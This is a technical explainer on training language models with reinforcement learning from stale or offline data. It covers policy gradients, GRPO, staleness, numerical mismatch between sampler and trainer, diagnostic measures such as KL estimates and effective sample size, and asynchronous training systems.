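# Off-policy and offline reinforcement learning for language models: how to train on data from an older policy

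## Why the training data comes from an older model, and what goes wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. For large language models, it comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. Developers use it to improve a model's mathematics, coding, tool use and manner with users. The textbook algorithms assume that the model learns from text it has just written with its current weights, which is called *on-policy* training. Training is *off-policy* when the text comes from a different model, which may be an older version of the same one, and *offline* when the text comes from a fixed dataset and nobody samples anything new. Most large training runs are off-policy to some degree, usually because of engineering constraints. The consequences range from slightly slower learning to a model that stops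 working.

### The policy, the reward and the gradient

In reinforcement learning a *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, the words and word fragments that it writes one at a time. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

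Here π is the *current policy*, the model with its latest weights. A *rollout* is one complete response generated for training or, for a model that works as an agent, one complete episode with its tool calls and their results. A reward function r(x, y) then gives the rollout a score. The score may come from a program that checks an answer or runs tests on code, from a second model that imitates human judgements, or from people. Training aims to maximise the expected reward, which for a single prompt (leaving x out of the notation) is

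J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y), summed over all possible responses y.

No computer can list all the responses, so the gradient of J has to come from samples. The reward of a given response doesn't depend on the weights, so ∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y). And because ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y),

∇J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = the average of r(y) ∇log π(y) over responses drawn from π.

This is the *policy gradient*. The vector ∇log π(y), called the *score* of the response, is the direction to move the weights to make y more likely. REINFORCE (Ronald Williams, 1992) applies the formula directly. It samples a response, multiplies its score by its reward, and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction.

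The estimates are noisy, and the standard cure is to subtract a *baseline* b, a typical reward for the prompt, so that the update uses r(y) − b. That difference is the *advantage*. On-policy, the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged, since the average score under π is Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes its baseline from the samples themselves. It draws several responses to each prompt and gives response i the advantage

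Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If one of four responses is correct and gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0, the correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. When all four responses get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. GRPO takes most of its other components from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), including *clipping*, which limits how far one batch can move the policy.

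Many runs also charge the model for moving away from where it began. They maximise

J_β(π) = expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the *reference policy*, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses from π. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook on post-training, describes the penalty as protection against excessive drift. The coefficient β sets its price (0.04 in the *DeepSeekMath* run). It also changes the target. Without the penalty the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, while the penalised optimum, which has a known formula, keeps some probability on everything that the reference policy could have produced.

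### Where the other policy comes from

The *sampling policy*, μ, is the source of the training text (much of the literature calls it the "behaviour policy"). Training is on-policy when μ and π are the same. They can differ because of a delay between sampling and training, because of numerical differences in how the two are computed, or because the text came from a source other than the model being trained.

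Training on data from an older model saves time because the trainer doesn't have to wait for new samples. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) collects measurements in which sampling took roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of the time in a training step. In the paper's own runs, which had shorter responses, sampling took 49% to 58%. A few slow responses cause much of the delay. In one run from *EfficientRollout* (2026), with a model of 7 billion parameters, half the responses finished within 13 seconds and 99% within 30, yet the batch took 88 seconds. Processors that finished early sat idle for most of that time.

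The waste is expensive because reinforcement learning runs are now so large. Lambert (2026) estimates in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that reinforcement learning used about 5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training for DeepSeek R1 (January 2025), and more than 1.7 times as many for Beam (October 2026).

So developers let sampling run in parallel with training. The trainer updates the weights while the sampler is still generating rollouts with old ones. A rollout's *staleness* is the number of weight updates between the version that generated it and the version that trains on it. According to *ReFlow* (2026), many systems hold this lag to a single version as a compromise between idle hardware and unstable training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its developers now use asynchronous sampling for nearly all their reinforcement learning tasks. In the system behind the *Solar Open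 2 Technical Report* (2026), the weights may change several times during a single rollout, so its beginning and end come from different versions of the model. Staleness also grows while a finished rollout waits in a queue, and *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates this lag from the lag that builds up during generation.

Even without parallel sampling, a system that waits for every rollout to finish before training goes off-policy if it makes several updates from one batch, because after the first update, the text comes from an older version of the model. GRPO allows several updates per batch, although the *DeepSeekMath* run made only one.

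Even at zero staleness, μ and π differ because of rounding. The sampler and the trainer are usually different programs, one optimized for generating text quickly and the other for computing gradients. They load the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, which is called a *numerical mismatch*. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an extreme example from a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 2. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, rollouts that look on-policy are therefore off-policy for the trainer.

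*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the best evidence that such rounding noise may not average out. The experimenters trained a 30-billion-parameter model twice with plain REINFORCE, making one update per batch so that the data was never stale. One run used an ordinary sampler, and the other used a slower one that reproduced the trainer's probabilities bit for bit. With the ordinary sampler, the training reward climbed to 0.574 and then, after step 280, fell to 0.255, while the reward on held-out competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. Such a sudden and lasting fall is called a *collapse*. With the exact sampler, the training reward reached 0.753 and the held-out reward reached 0.534. A 1.7-billion-parameter model showed the same contrast in stability.

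Finally, the data may be a fixed collection of worked solutions by people, answers from a stronger model, or logs from earlier runs. Sometimes the aim is to avoid waste, since strictly on-policy training discards each rollout after one update. Slow rewards can also leave little choice. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) note in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that in code generation, web tasks and human feedback, a reward can take minutes or hours to arrive, and a model that waits for each one learns very slowly. Data written by people brings a further difficulty, because there is no record of μ's probabilities to compare with π's.

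### What the gradient formula turns into

Suppose a developer ignores all this and applies REINFORCE to text from μ. The average update is now

Σ μ(y) r(y) ∇log π(y).

This is no longer the gradient of the expected reward, as *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) points out. The derivation above relied on π(y)∇log π(y) being equal to ∇π(y), which no longer holds when μ(y) replaces the first π(y). Multiplying each term by the *importance ratio* π(y)/μ(y) would correct the formula, but it can add severe noise.

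The uncorrected update is still the gradient of something, however. Neither μ nor r depends on the weights, so it is the exact gradient of

L(π) = Σ μ(y) r(y) log π(y).

When rewards are positive, maximising L trains the model to imitate the old responses. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) identifies this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given text, except that each response is weighted by its reward. The model that maximises L gives each response a probability proportional to μ × reward, so how common a response was in the old data matters as much as how good it is.

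### One prompt, three answers

A small example shows how much this can cost. A prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards 1, 0.6 and 0. A fixed dataset contains them at rates of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Let the policy have one adjustable number z for each answer, with π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b). Under this rule, raising z_a changes log π(a) at the rate 1 − π(a) and changes the log-probability of every other answer at the rate −π(a). Adding up the contributions, the uncorrected update to z_a is

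μ(a) r(a) − π(a) · Σ μ(b) r(b).

The sum is the average reward in the data, 0.05 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.59. Training stops changing the policy when the update is zero for every answer, which happens when π(a) = μ(a) r(a) / 0.59.

| Answer | Reward | Share of the data | μ × reward | Uncorrected training settles at | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 8.5% | 100% |
| B | 0.6 | 90% | 0.54 | 91.5% | 0% |
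| C | 0 | 5% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The bad answer disappears, but the best answer ends with a probability of 8.5%, and the expected reward rises only from 0.59 to about 0.63 when it could have reached 1. More data in the same proportions wouldn't help, since the calculation already assumes an unlimited supply. A different starting point wouldn't help either, because Arnal and colleagues prove that, for policies of this simple kind, training converges to the same limit wherever it begins.

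With fresh sampling, the update to z_a is π(a) · (r(a) − J(π)). If both methods start from π = μ, their first steps are identical, and each raises z_A by 0.0205 times the learning rate. After that, the uncorrected update to z_A is 0.05 − 0.59 π(A), which shrinks as A becomes more likely and reaches zero when π(A) is 8.5%. The on-policy update is π(A) · (1 − J(π)), which stays positive as long as any worse answer has any probability, so π(A) converges to 100%.

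A middle course is to train until the policy settles, collect a new dataset from it, and repeat. Each round multiplies the probabilities by the rewards, so after n rounds π is proportional to μ × rewardⁿ. Answer A's probability reaches 8.5% after one round, 20% after three, 54% after six and 90% after ten. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux, 2020) shows that, for positive rewards, on-policy REINFORCE amounts to taking one small step of a round and then resampling immediately.

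Subtracting a baseline, as GRPO does, changes where off-policy training ends up, whereas on-policy it only reduces noise. If we subtract the data's mean reward of 0.59, the update to z_a becomes μ(a) · (r(a) − 0.59), which no longer depends on π. It is 0.0205 for A, 0.009 for B and −0.0295 for C at every step. A grows fastest and eventually takes all the probability, which is the right result, but it depends on these particular numbers. If the data instead contains A at 2% and B at 93%, the updates become about 0.008 for A and 0.020 for B, and B takes all the probability even though A is the best answer. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, construct a similar case, with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, in which training on group-mean advantages converges to the second-best answer. Negative rewards can also make L grow without limit as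 the probability of a penalised response goes to zero, and Le Roux and colleagues trace the degeneration of naive off-policy REINFORCE to this.

The example depends on graded rewards. If answers are simply right or wrong, μ × reward is zero for every wrong one, and uncorrected training reaches the optimum in a toy world where each answer has its own adjustable number. But a real model shares its weights across all prompts and sees only a few responses to each, so old data can still hold it back. A comparison in *DeepSeekMath* supports this. The developers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model only on responses with correct answers, taken either from the starting model or from the model as it trained. The two versions performed about equally early on, when they were learning from nearly the same text, but the one with fresh samples later performed clearly better.

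The other qualification is that data from an outside source can be better than the model's own. The resting point depends on μ and the rewards, not on the current policy. If a stronger model had supplied the data, with A at 60%, B at 35% and C at 5%, uncorrected training would have settled at 74% for A. Ghosh and colleagues make the general point that samples from a good enough policy can be more useful than the model's own. This is why copying a strong teacher works so well, and why the age or source of the data doesn't by itself determine how useful it is.

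### When the source moves with the model

A fixed dataset at least stays where it is. In a live system the sampler keeps receiving new weights from the trainer, and small errors have a chance to build on each other. Marek and Ryabinin explain how by splitting the average update at each token into two parts:

average of (reward × score) = average reward × average score + covariance of reward and score,

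with every average taken over text from μ. The covariance is the useful signal, since it records which tokens went together with high reward. The other term they call *drift*. It contains no information about which responses succeeded. On-policy it is zero, because the average score is zero. Off-policy it pulls the model towards the sampler whenever the average reward is positive. In the three-answer setting, if every answer earned a reward of 1 there would be nothing to learn, but the uncorrected update to z_a would still be μ(a) − π(a).

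If μ is fixed, this pull does limited harm because it stops once π matches μ. But a live sampler is a copy of the trainer, slightly distorted by rounding or delay. Each update pulls the trainer towards the distortion, the system copies the new weights back to the sampler, and the sampler distorts them again, so the trainer keeps drifting. GRPO's group mean reduces this drift but doesn't remove it, because advantages average to zero only over a group of whole responses. Partway through a response, the expected advantage is positive if the response is promising and negative if it is failing.

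To test the idea, Marek and Ryabinin trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and slightly perturbed the sampler's weights to create a mismatch of known size. When they trained on fixed data, only rewards of 1 and 0 gave stable learning. With the live, perturbed sampler, those rewards were the least stable choice and group-centred rewards were the most stable. This reversal fits their account well, though it comes from a small model and an artificial disturbance. If it holds more widely, a remedy tested only on fixed data may do nothing for a live system, or make it worse.

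### Why language models are a harder case than games or robots

Researchers met these problems long before language models. *Statistically Efficient Off-Policy Policy Gradients* (2020) reviews the classical methods. The oldest reweights REINFORCE by importance ratios accumulated over the episode. Off-PAC, which Thomas Degris and colleagues introduced in 2012, avoids part of the difficulty by not correcting for how often the data puts the agent in each situation. In *IMPALA* (2018), Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues built a system for video games that resembles today's asynchronous training. Many "actors" play with slightly outdated weights while a central learner trains the latest ones, and a correction called V-trace, based on capped importance ratios, compensates for the lag. A parallel line of work, offline reinforcement learning, dealt with fixed datasets and converged on *pessimism*, which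 means giving an action a value at the low end of what is plausible when the data contains little evidence about it.

These ideas only partly carry over to language models. A response can run to thousands of tokens, and small differences in token probability multiply. If the current policy gives each token of a 5,000-token response 0.1% more probability than the sampler did, it gives the whole response about 148 times as much. Cao and colleagues point out that the variance from reweighting whole responses typically grows exponentially with length, and that another classical tool, a learned estimate of each action's value, adds substantial overhead.

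A language model also has far more possible actions than a player with a few buttons on a game controller. It chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more at every step, so any dataset holds only a tiny fraction of the responses it could give. Each prompt is in effect a separate problem with a handful of attempts, and learning works only because similar prompts have similar solutions, as Arnal and colleagues remark.

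Off-policy learning is in some ways easier with language models than in classical reinforcement learning. Writing a token only adds it to the text, with no random effects, at least when no outside tool is involved. The model also computes a probability for every possible next token, so a developer can calculate the average score at each position exactly. This average is the factor in the drift that should be zero, and Marek and Ryabinin describe computing it as intractable in classical off-policy learning.

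Outdated data can take much longer to replace for a language model than for a small game-playing network. The networks in *IMPALA* had between 1.2 and 1.6 million parameters, and the system processed up to 250,000 game frames a second, so a developer could throw away an outdated episode and quickly play another. A language model may need hours or even days to finish one programming task, and by then the weights that started it can be many updates old.

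## Measuring how far the data is from the current model

The basic measurement compares two probabilities for the same token. The sampler records μ(yₜ), the probability it gave the token when writing the rollout, and the trainer computes π(yₜ), the probability under its latest weights. The *log-ratio*, log(π(yₜ)/μ(yₜ)), is zero when the two probabilities are equal, positive when the token has become more likely, and negative when it has become less likely. The log-ratio of the whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios.

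### Separating staleness from numerical mismatch

A large log-ratio may come from staleness or from numerical mismatch, and a developer needs to know which, because fresher data won't fix a rounding problem. The trainer can separate them by computing a third probability, π_old(yₜ), with its own software but with the old weights that the sampler used. Then

log π(yₜ)/μ(yₜ) = log π(yₜ)/π_old(yₜ) + log π_old(yₜ)/μ(yₜ).

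The term with π and π_old measures staleness, because the trainer computes both probabilities and only the weights differ. The term with π_old and μ measures numerical mismatch, because the trainer and the sampler compute these probabilities from the same weights. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.50, the trainer gives it 0.48 with the same weights, and the latest weights raise that to 0.60. The staleness term is log(0.60/0.48) = 0.22, the mismatch term is log(0.48/0.50) = −0.04, and the total is 0.18. When the terms have opposite signs, as here, they offset each other, so the total can be small even if the individual gaps are larger.

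The split separates mismatch from staleness only if the trainer computes π_old with exactly the weights that generated the token. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) documents an open-source training library that computes π_old when the trainer starts on a batch. If the rollouts came from an earlier version of the model, the mismatch term also includes their staleness. A system that changes the weights in the middle of a response would have to record which version generated each token. Computing π_old also requires an extra pass through the model, and developers who skip it can log only the total.

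Numerical mismatch varies greatly from token to token. In one experiment from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, the average absolute mismatch in log-probability across a batch was small, but the largest was close to 1.0, so one program gave a token about 2.7 times the probability the other did. In a maths solution by an 8-billion-parameter model, the sampler followed "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer, with the same weights, gave a 56% probability to a colon and a line break instead.

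An average can hide such tokens, so logging the maximum and high percentiles also helps. Microsoft (2026) does this for agents that use tools, because the problem grows in the tail of the distribution. It also keeps separate statistics for text before and after a tool call.

### Why counting updates is not enough

Staleness, counted in updates, is easy to log, but it doesn't measure how far the probabilities have moved. Ten updates at a low learning rate may change the model less than one at a high rate. The count also leaves out the numerical mismatch between sampler and trainer, which the learning rate can affect too. When Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) cut the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ in *Beyond Precision*, this mismatch stayed much smaller. They suspect that large, noisy updates move the weights into regions where rounding errors have bigger effects, but they leave this as an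 open question.

The harm from a given lag also depends on the task and the algorithm. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with a standard correction that caps importance ratios, a maths run collapsed at a lag of 10 updates and a tool-use run at a lag of 2. With the paper's variance-controlled method, a maths run remained stable at a lag of 128.

Staleness labels can understate the age of the data. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) make four updates per training step in *Prosperity before Collapse*, so the data they label "stale-0" is up to three updates old.

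### Averaging the log-ratios

The most common summary of a batch is an estimate of the KL divergence between the sampling policy and the current policy. Writing rₜ for π(yₜ)/μ(yₜ) and N for the number of tokens, it is

KL estimate = −(1/N) Σ log rₜ.

The true divergence is never negative, but individual terms in the sum used to estimate it can be, and they can cancel positive terms. For example, if one token has a ratio of 2 and another has a ratio of 0.5, their log-ratios are 0.69 and −0.69, so the estimate is zero even though the model has doubled one probability and halved the other. Zheng and colleagues point out that a token that has become much more likely lowers the estimate, even though such tokens can destabilise training.

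They prefer the *second moment* of the log-ratio, on which they also build a masking method called M2PO:

M₂ = (1/N) Σ (log rₜ)².

Squaring removes the signs, so nothing cancels, and it gives extreme tokens more weight. For the same two tokens, M₂ is (0.48 + 0.48)/2 = 0.48. Another option, usually called K3, averages r − 1 − log r, which is also never negative for any token. Over many samples, K3 approaches the same KL divergence as the ordinary estimate. For these two tokens, it is 0.25.

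Cancellation is worst in small samples. The ratio must average 1 over tokens drawn from μ, so if the only possible ratios are 2 and 0.5, halvings must be twice as common as doublings. A large batch would then give a KL estimate of (2/3 − 1/3) × 0.69 = 0.23. Real gaps are usually much smaller and harder to estimate. When typical log-ratios are around 0.02, the true divergence is about half of M₂, or 0.0002, a hundredth of the size of a typical term. The estimate then needs about 10,000 independent tokens for its random error to fall to the size of the divergence. A single response is often too short for this, but a batch of millions of tokens is large enough.

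Some familiar metrics also let positive and negative log-ratios cancel. Li shows that the *perplexity ratio*, which compares the trainer's perplexity on a response with the sampler's, is the exponential of the average negative log-ratio. Zhang and colleagues take the absolute difference between the trainer's and sampler's log-probabilities for each whole response, which prevents differences from cancelling across responses but not across tokens within a response.

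The choice of probabilities matters as much as the choice of average. In one of the GRPO runs from the zero-mismatch study, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the KL estimate compared π with π_old, which left out the sampler. The training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the ordinary estimate and K3 both stayed nearly flat for 700 steps. The paper attributes the ordinary estimate's low value to cancellation. But K3 can't cancel, so both estimates probably stayed flat because the ratio didn't contain the mismatch term. In a companion run that used the sampler's recorded probabilities, both estimates rose noticeably as the reward fell.

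### Effective sample size

An algorithm that corrects for old data by reweighting responses needs a measure of how uneven the weights are. If response i has weight wᵢ = π(yᵢ)/μ(yᵢ), the *effective sample size* is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted responses that would be about as informative. Eight responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 8. If one has a weight of 8 and the others have weights of 1, it falls to 225/71, or about 3.2. If the largest weight is instead 148, as for the 5,000-token response described earlier, it falls to about 1.1, and the update depends almost entirely on that one response.

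Huang and colleagues relate the effective sample size to the noise in the gradient. If the weights and the individual gradients are only weakly related, the variance of the weighted average is approximately the variance of one gradient divided by the effective sample size. A batch of 512 responses with an effective sample size of 10 therefore gives an update about as noisy as one from 10 responses sampled from the current model.

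The effective sample size is related to the *chi-square divergence*, χ², which is the average of (w − 1)² over samples from μ. When the weights average 1, the effective size as a share of the batch is 1/(1 + χ²). Zheng and colleagues prove that if every ratio lies between 1/R and R, then χ² is at most R² times the second moment, M₂. A low M₂ therefore limits how uneven the token ratios can be, as long as none is extreme. It is a much weaker guarantee for whole responses, because a response's ratio is the product of thousands of token ratios.

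Libraries often report the effective size as a fraction of the batch, so 1 means all the weights are equal. *Training inference mismatch*, a page in the manual of another training library, swift, describes a setting that logs this and the other measures without changing the training. A value slightly below 1 isn't necessarily a problem. Huang and colleagues found that even synchronous runs fall below 1, and they use the value from the first on-policy step as their reference.

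### Coverage: what the data leaves out

All these measures use responses in the data, so they give no direct information about responses that never appear there. *Coverage* describes how well the data includes the responses a given policy would produce. One definition uses the largest value of π(y)/μ(y) over all possible responses, where a smaller value means better coverage.

Suppose a maths problem has the correct answer 18, and a fixed dataset contains 100 responses to it. Sixty give the answer 12, which earns a partial reward of 0.6 for a mostly sound method, and forty give 15, which earns nothing. None gives 18. After training on other problems, the current policy has come to favour 18:

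| Answer | Reward | Share of the data | Current policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.6 | 60% | 6% | 0.1 |
| 15 | 0 | 40% | 4% | 0.1 |
| 18 | 1 | 0% | 90% | unbounded |

Every response in the dataset has a weight of 0.1. Since the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 100 out of 100, even though the data contains nothing about what the model now does 90% of the time. The average weight reveals the problem because it should be near 1 but is 0.1, which is the share of the current policy's probability that falls on answers in the data. The KL estimate of 2.3 and the second moment of 5.3 are also very high. But no measure computed from this data can show whether the move to 18 was good, because the results would be identical if the model had moved to 21, which is wrong.

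Theorists distinguish two levels of coverage. *All-policy coverage* requires the data to cover every policy the learner might adopt. Cao and colleagues explain that algorithms typically need it when they have no protection against overestimating what the data doesn't include. *Single-policy coverage* requires the data to cover only one good policy, and a suitable algorithm is then guaranteed to do about as well as that policy, given enough data.

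In the example, all-policy coverage fails because the learner might adopt the policy "always answer 18", whose ratio is unbounded. Single-policy coverage holds for "always answer 12", whose largest ratio is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. A pessimistic algorithm can therefore guarantee a reward close to 0.6. No algorithm can guarantee a reward of 1 from these responses alone, because the responses would look the same if the correct answer were 21. Adding one response with the answer 18 would reduce the largest ratio for "always answer 18" to about 100, which is finite, but the guarantees weaken as the ratio grows.

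All-policy coverage is unattainable in practice for language models, because a model can always shift towards text that no dataset contains. Single-policy coverage is more realistic, and a developer can roughly estimate it by counting the prompts for which the data contains no successful response. Gaps in coverage are easier to correct in a live system, because once the current policy gives 18 a high probability, the sampler will soon produce it and the reward function will score it.

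### Which signals moved before training failed

*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs that used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, to reason over several turns with a tool. The runs used L20 GPUs and collected 1,024 rollouts per step, 16 for each of 64 prompts. The on-policy runs made one update from all 1,024, and the off-policy runs made an update from every 256. All four runs learned steadily at first, but then the *gradient norm*, the overall size of the gradient, suddenly exploded and the model collapsed. The usual fixes didn't help. Since even the on-policy runs failed, the researchers turned to the gap between the sampler and the trainer.

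*LLM-RL Training Stability* (Lu, 2025), which summarises this study and related work, reports that a spike in the sampler-trainer KL estimate often comes before a collapse. The gap between sampler and trainer is widest for tokens with very low probability, and the model writes more of these after reading unfamiliar text from a tool. *LLM RL Training-Rollout Mismatch* (Wang, 2026) lists further signs from the study: the reward and the *entropy* of the trainer's policy (how widely it spreads its probability over possible tokens) fluctuated abnormally, and the gradient norm and the trainer's perplexity on the sampled text exploded together.

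The normal size of the gap depends on the hardware. Lu gives typical KL estimates of 0.0005 to 0.001 on H20 GPUs, 0.001 to 0.01 on L20s and 0.01 to 1 on A100s. Lu also reports that a run that collapsed on L20s could become stable immediately when resumed on H20s. A threshold copied from another system may therefore mean little, and a change from a run's own early level is easier to interpret.

Four failed runs are too few to show how reliably the gap predicts collapse. Liu and colleagues also later corrected some of their readings of the figures and limited each claim to the runs that support it. Other evidence on timing is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths, the gap rose sharply at about the same time as validation accuracy fell, near step 300, so it gave little warning.

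Response length increased much earlier in that experiment. Around step 100, about 200 steps before the collapse, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gradient error from mismatch that grows with the square of the length, so tripling the length makes the bound nine times as high. But models also write more when they are learning to reason better, so a sudden jump doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong, though it is a reason to watch the other measures closely.

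In runs with stale data, the effective sample size fell before performance did. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition maths at a lag of 10 updates. The effective size declined and then collapsed, after which the KL estimate spiked and both reward and accuracy dropped sharply. They saw the same order in a smaller model on school maths and in a number puzzle. All these runs reweighted whole responses, so a low effective size directly meant noisy updates. The effective size may be a weaker predictor for algorithms that don't use such weights.

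The gradient norm is a less dependable warning of collapse. In the GRPO run whose KL estimate stayed flat, the reward began falling well before the gradient norm spiked. In Huang and colleagues' tool-use run, by contrast, the gradient norm spiked briefly just before the collapse. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* also offers a more direct check, which recomputes the probabilities of the training tokens after an update and tests whether the direction of each change matched the sign of the token's advantage. Over the first 10 steps of one run, 17.3% moved in the wrong direction, while none did with the exact sampler. The check can reveal a fault almost immediately, but nobody has established what percentage predicts a collapse.

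Numerical differences, reward design and optimiser settings can all cause similar symptoms, so a suspicious reading does not by itself identify the cause. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes a workflow in which developers detect a discrepancy, trace it step by step to its source, and then confirm the fix with a controlled test.

The *clip fraction*, the share of tokens whose updates the algorithm blocks because their ratios have moved too far from 1, is a sign of a different kind of failure. Zheng and colleagues found that it was negligible in on-policy training but averaged 1.22% with data 256 updates old. This small share matters because, across 90 million tokens from such a run, those with ratios furthest from 1 tended to be the ones where the model was least certain what to write, and such tokens often carry the most useful information. The clipped run learned slowly and reached a lower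 accuracy. A low clip fraction isn't a sign of safety either, because without clipping the model learned faster for a while and then collapsed.

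## Shrinking the gap before changing the objective

A developer who has measured the gap can shrink it before looking for an objective that tolerates it. Generating rollouts with a more recent policy reduces staleness, and matching the sampler's arithmetic more closely to the trainer's reduces numerical mismatch. Both usually slow training somewhat, so the developer has to decide how much of the gap is worth removing.

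### Running the sampler and the trainer at the same time

*Synchronous* training waits for the last response in a batch before each update, while *asynchronous* training runs sampling and training at the same time. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, which compares 16 open-source training libraries, explains that using separate GPUs for sampling and training isn't enough to make them overlap. If the trainer still waits for every response and the sampler still waits for the new weights, one group of GPUs sits idle while the other works.

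Suppose sampling a batch takes 60 seconds and training on it takes 40, each on its own GPUs. An update takes 100 seconds if the sampler and trainer take turns. If the trainer instead works on the previous batch while the sampler writes the next one, an update takes 60 seconds, and the data is one policy version old.

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues tested this exchange in *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), when most reinforcement learning for language models still relied on reward models trained on human preferences. Older data gave a worse training signal, but larger models tolerated it better, as did online DPO, an algorithm that learns from pairs of better and worse responses. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained about 40% faster than in a synchronous run and performed equally well, and a 1-billion-parameter model reached the synchronous accuracy on school maths about 70% faster. The responses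 were short by today's standards, so one slow response couldn't hold up a batch for long. Later systems generated longer responses, so asynchronous training could save them more time, but they also had more staleness to control.

### Capping staleness

*Li²SAO* (2026) limits staleness by discarding any sample whose lag exceeds a set maximum. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines frequent weight updates with *backpressure*, which holds back sampling when the training queue fills up. The lag in its experiments was small enough that its developers added no further correction for old data. Discarding samples wastes the work done to generate them. It also removes mostly slow rollouts, which tend to be long, so the remaining data can shift towards shorter responses. Backpressure avoids both problems but leaves some sampling hardware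 idle.

AReaL, a training system that Fu, Gao and colleagues introduced in 2025, controls staleness before a rollout begins. If N is the number of rollouts started so far, B the batch size, i the current version of the weights and η the maximum lag, the system starts another rollout only while

⌊(N − 1)/B⌋ ≤ i + η,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With batches of 512, a maximum lag of 4 and weights at version 10, the system can have started at most 15 × 512 = 7,680 rollouts. It then waits for the next update.

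Fu and colleagues varied the maximum lag while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths. They compared ordinary PPO with a "decoupled" version that separates the correction for old data from the limit on how far each update can move the policy. The synchronous run scored about 42% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. At a maximum lag of 4, ordinary PPO scored about 23% and the decoupled version about 42%. With no limit on lag, even the decoupled version fell to about 37%. Ordinary PPO did better at a lag of 8 than at 4, so individual scores are noisy, but the decoupled version scored higher at every lag. The full system trained up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems.

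A cap on lag that suits one algorithm may be too loose or too strict for another. In *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model learned to use a Python tool at a lag of about 8. It beat a GRPO run at a lag of about 1 by 6.8 percentage points, with the same budget of 102,400 rollouts. The GRPO run also had two sharp drops in accuracy despite its fresher data. Because the two runs used different algorithms, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staleness, but it shows that keeping the lag near 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for steady training.

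A cap also limits the number of updates, which is only a rough guide to how far the probabilities have moved. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) describes two training setups for software engineering tasks that had similar lags, but the average absolute log-ratio was about twice as large in one as in the other.

### Changing the weights in the middle of a response

PipelineRL (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) reduces policy lag in long responses by sending new weights to the sampler while it is still generating them. The sampler pauses briefly to load the weights, then continues from the text it has already generated.

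Suppose a response takes as long to write as eight updates take to compute. If the sampler keeps the same weights throughout, every token is eight versions old when the response is finished. If it loads new weights after each update, the first eighth of the response is eight versions old, the next eighth is seven, and so on down to one for the last, for an average of 4.5. The trainer can still compute an importance ratio for each token if the sampler records each token's probability as it writes, as the system in *Li²SAO* does.

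The sampler stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a *key-value cache* so that it doesn't have to compute them again, but these results are out of date after a weight change. AReaL recomputes them, while PipelineRL keeps them to save time. In PipelineRL, the next token's probability therefore comes from new weights applied to old results, and no single version of the model would reproduce it exactly. On 128 H100 GPUs, PipelineRL trained a model on long-form reasoning about twice as fast as conventional training.

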